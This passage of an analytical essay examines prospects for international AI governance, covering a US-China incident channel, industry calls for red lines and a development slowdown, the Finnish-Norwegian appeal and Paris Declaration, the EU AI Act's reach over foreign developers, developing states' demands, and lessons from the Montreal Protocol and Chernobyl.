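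Setting up an incident channel is close to a pure coordination problem. Suppose an AI agent run by a Chinese company breaks into an American electricity network by mistake. China would want to explain before the United States retaliates, and the United States would want to know whether it is under attack. Both would gain from a working phone line, and neither would have to slow down its AI developers to get one. The promise about military decisions requires more of them, but neither government has offered the other a way to check that it is being kept.

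The United States also joins groups it leads. In November 2026, it and a small group of partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, under an initiative called Pax Silica. The declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*. Unlike a common safety standard, which would restrain American companies, supply-chain security protects them.

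The United States is therefore an obstacle because strict rules would go against its interests. It hosts most of the leading developers, so it would bear much of the cost of those rules, and few coalitions could afford to exclude it from their markets. A shared threat seems more likely than exclusion to change its position. For example, both governments have reason to fear criminals with powerful open-weight models, whichever country the models come from.

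### Companies that ask for rules

Some of the strongest pressure on Washington comes from the AI industry. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including senior staff and founders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). With less than a month left, governments have not made one.

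In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in frontier AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. That month OpenAI also called for international standards led by the United States. A US-led body would probably be the easiest kind for Washington to accept and the hardest for Beijing. It would also suit OpenAI, because its testing methods might become the standard.

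In November, Amodei set out a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain.

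Sacks's criticism has some merit. If outside testing cost $30 million per model, a company with $50 billion in annual sales could easily absorb the expense, while a challenger with $100 million in sales would spend 30% of its revenue to test one. But Amodei's plan targets frontier companies, so it would spare most start-ups, and the waiting period would apply to the leading companies themselves. The criticism is a better argument for setting the threshold carefully than for having no rules.

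A waiting period in only one country could also help foreign rivals catch up. In September 2026 a Chinese open-weight model was about five months behind an American one at cyberattacks. If only American developers waited 60 to 90 days, they could lose two or three of those five months with each generation of models. The loss might be much smaller, because they could keep improving the next model by other means while they waited. Even a smaller loss would give them a reason to want China bound by the same rule, which American law cannot achieve.

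Governments often resist international rules on behalf of their industries, so support from companies removes one domestic obstacle. That support has not been enough so far, and the US administration appears to care about the American lead for reasons other than industry's interests.

### The middle powers' call

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026). The first signatories also included Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, along with Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. Britain, France and Japan were not on the first list.

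They asked companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region obtain the expertise to test models. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models reach certain levels of ability.

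The request to companies is odd, since only a government can make a test mandatory. The institution would do the first two jobs of policy coordination and perhaps the third, but the signatories did not mention penalties. Its role in calling states together would be more original. If a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for instance, members would meet at once instead of waiting for an annual conference. The institution would first have to learn what the model could do, and for most frontier models that information is held in the United States or China.

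The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) partly addresses this problem. The leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone signed it on 9 November, alongside Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and five other companies. The developers promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to build in ways to shut down models they control. Three large American companies were willing to make these promises to foreign governments even though the US government did not sign.

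The developers' promises in the Paris Call have large gaps. They agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and Google, Meta and every Chinese developer did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth. Signing a stronger text might not be enough either. Magliveras points out that the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, a binding treaty, still had no ratifications in August 2026.

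Most middle powers have reason to want common rules, because they use foreign models and would suffer from an accident but have little control over the companies involved. Their main obstacle is that few of them could test a frontier model on their own, let alone stop one. Pooling their testing institutes would help with testing, but their ability to stop a model depends on how much developers need customers in their countries.

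Their interests could also change if they build leading models, because they would then have more to lose from strict rules. In March 2026 Canada and Norway agreed to look at working together on computing capacity and on frontier models of their own, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026). A joint statement by Britain and Norway in November covered defence as well as international governance.

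A threat can change a state's view of a treaty. Finland joined the Ottawa Treaty against anti-personnel mines in 2012, left in January 2026 because of Russia, and now plans to buy a million mines for €100 million. Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, considers what this means for Finland's appeal for global AI controls. Leaving one treaty does not make the appeal insincere, but a government that feels threatened may also leave an agreement on military AI.

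### Is a third of the world economy enough?

By IMF estimates for 2025, the EU and the other countries that first signed the Finnish-Norwegian call or the Paris Declaration produce about a third of the world's output, compared with about a quarter for the United States and about a sixth for China. Such a coalition would be a very large market if it acted together. But only eight of the EU's 27 member states were on the first list of signatories, and von der Leyen's signature does not commit the rest.

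A coalition's leverage also depends on how much a developer would lose by refusing its terms, not only on the coalition's size. Suppose a developer earns $6 billion a year in profit from the coalition's customers, and independently testing every new model before releasing it anywhere would cost $3 billion. The developer would rather comply than lose the market. But if it could sell those customers an older, tested model and still earn $4 billion from them, it would lose only $2 billion by refusing, and would release its newest model untested everywhere else.

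Something like this has happened on a small scale. In 2024, after complaining that European regulation was unpredictable, Meta withheld from EU users the versions of its Llama 3.2 model that could process images. That protected Europeans from any risks of running the model in Europe, but not from attacks by someone using it elsewhere. To prevent such attacks, the coalition would have to make access depend on how a company tests all its models, including those it sells only outside the coalition. This rule would be more effective, but also much more likely to provoke the United States.

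Retaliation may be the greater difficulty. The United States threatened supporters of the IMO's carbon charge, and in August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A small state that enforced an AI rule alone would be an easy target. If the rule took effect only once enough large economies had adopted it, the states adopting it would share the risk, as Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest.

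The coalition also includes the Netherlands, which could threaten to withhold ASML's chipmaking machines, but this threat is hard to believe because the Dutch government depends on the United States for its defence and American companies supply some of the machines' parts. The coalition probably has enough influence to obtain tests of models sold in its markets and information about them, but it has too little to stop a leading state from developing a model for its own use.

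### The EU's rules for foreign developers

The EU can regulate AI without waiting for a coalition. Its AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It also covers AI systems run from abroad if their output is used in the EU, with exceptions that include military uses. Most foreign providers of general-purpose models must appoint a representative in the EU.

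The European Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

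The EU gets around state disinterest differently, by regulating the foreign company, so it needs nothing from the company's government. This works for models with paying European customers. But it gives other governments no direct reason to regulate, and providers of general-purpose models have no duties under it until their models reach the European market. A developer that uses its best model in-house for a year before selling it could do much of the risky work before those duties begin.

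European data protection law shows how the EU could press governments as well. Companies can send personal data freely to countries whose protections the Commission has found adequate, which is a form of jurisdictional certification. South Korea amended its privacy law in 2020 and was found adequate in 2021. Even the United States changed its rules after the EU's top court struck down two arrangements for sending data there. In 2022 President Biden limited surveillance and created a court to hear Europeans' complaints, and the Commission approved a new arrangement in 2023.

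The precedent is encouraging because it shows that a large market can win a change from a much more reluctant state. But the change was modest, since American intelligence agencies kept most of their powers. American companies also badly wanted the arrangement. A similar system for AI might offer simpler European procedures to developers from states with good regulators. That would probably appeal to South Korea or Canada, but it is less likely to persuade the United States to let foreigners decide whether its regulator is good enough.

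The EU could easily join an AI body, since it already has a regulator and a law. It would mainly resist a common standard weaker than its own, especially if other members expected it to accept their certificates.

### What developing states ask for

Most developing countries have had little part in writing AI rules. A UN advisory body reported in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of the seven prominent initiatives it examined outside the UN. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua.

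These countries generally ask for access to AI and computing power, training for their people and a vote on the rules. In August 2025, the General Assembly created two bodies that respond to some of these requests. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual report, which must inform policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together once a year and held its first session in July 2026.

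The panel should be quite useful to a ministry that cannot afford its own researchers, because its assessment is not written by a company or a great power. The Dialogue gives every country a seat but makes no binding decisions, so there is little to vote on. Neither body has computing power to distribute. Zeng and colleagues mention a separate report by the Secretary-General on voluntary ways to pay for training. Magliveras thinks the UN's initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation, and says nobody there is discussing a treaty on AI.

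China's organisation promises more of what these countries want. Its main functions include access and training, and each member has a vote, but it has yet to show how much it can deliver. For now, governments need not choose between China's organisation and other arrangements. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both the Shanghai agreement and the Finnish-Norwegian call. Kazakhstan's president praised China's leadership in July and endorsed the Finnish-Norwegian call in September. Supporting both is sensible while neither requires anything of them, but it would become harder if one body required its members to exclude AI from the other body's members.

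Most developing states are held back by indifference and a lack of capacity. Exclusion from foreign markets could force such a state to pass a law, but judging by grey-listing, the law might change little in practice. Side payments seem better suited to these states.

The Montreal Protocol is a good precedent for using money to persuade states to join an AI body. China and India stayed out of the 1987 treaty partly because replacing ozone-damaging chemicals would be expensive. In 1990 the parties created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The treaty's trade ban also gave them a reason to join, so the fund does not fully explain their decisions.

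An equivalent for AI would not have to be expensive. If 40 countries each needed $5 million a year for a small regulator, the total would be $200 million a year, which is little for a group of rich states. It is still ten times the $20 million that Xi promised at Shenzhen for a range of Asia-Pacific cooperation. Access to computing power would cost more, and donors would have to decide which models were safe to share.

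A vote is harder to provide, because states with frontier developers are unlikely to let a simple majority of countries decide which models those developers may release. The Montreal Protocol again suggests a compromise. When its parties cannot reach consensus, many of their decisions need a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. An AI body could require separate majorities of states with frontier developers and states without them. Each group could then block a bad rule, but the first group would have so few members that one or two of them could also block a good one.

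### What a serious accident might change

Smaller incidents have not produced binding global rules. Zeng and colleagues report that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from an OECD monitor based on news reports, so part of the rise reflects greater press attention. But most of these incidents were too small, or too easy for one country to deal with, to change what a government wanted from other countries.

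A disaster can bring quick agreement on some subjects. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a treaty that requires states to notify others of a nuclear accident whose effects may cross borders, and another on emergency assistance. The notification treaty took effect that October. Governments took until 1994 to adopt a treaty on the safety of nuclear power stations, which relies on members reviewing one another's reports and sets no penalties.

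The theory predicts this order, since every state wants to hear about its neighbour's accident but few want foreigners to judge their power stations. The United States and China have already agreed on an incident channel without waiting for a disaster. An accident might well lead other governments to join them, but it would not necessarily make them more willing to accept inspections or delays.

The response would also depend on which country's model was involved. If a Chinese model caused great damage in the United States, the US government might ban Chinese models and press American developers to move faster. If an American model did the damage, the government would find it harder to argue that American developers needed no supervision. It might then create a domestic regulator, which the United States would need before an AI body could certify it.
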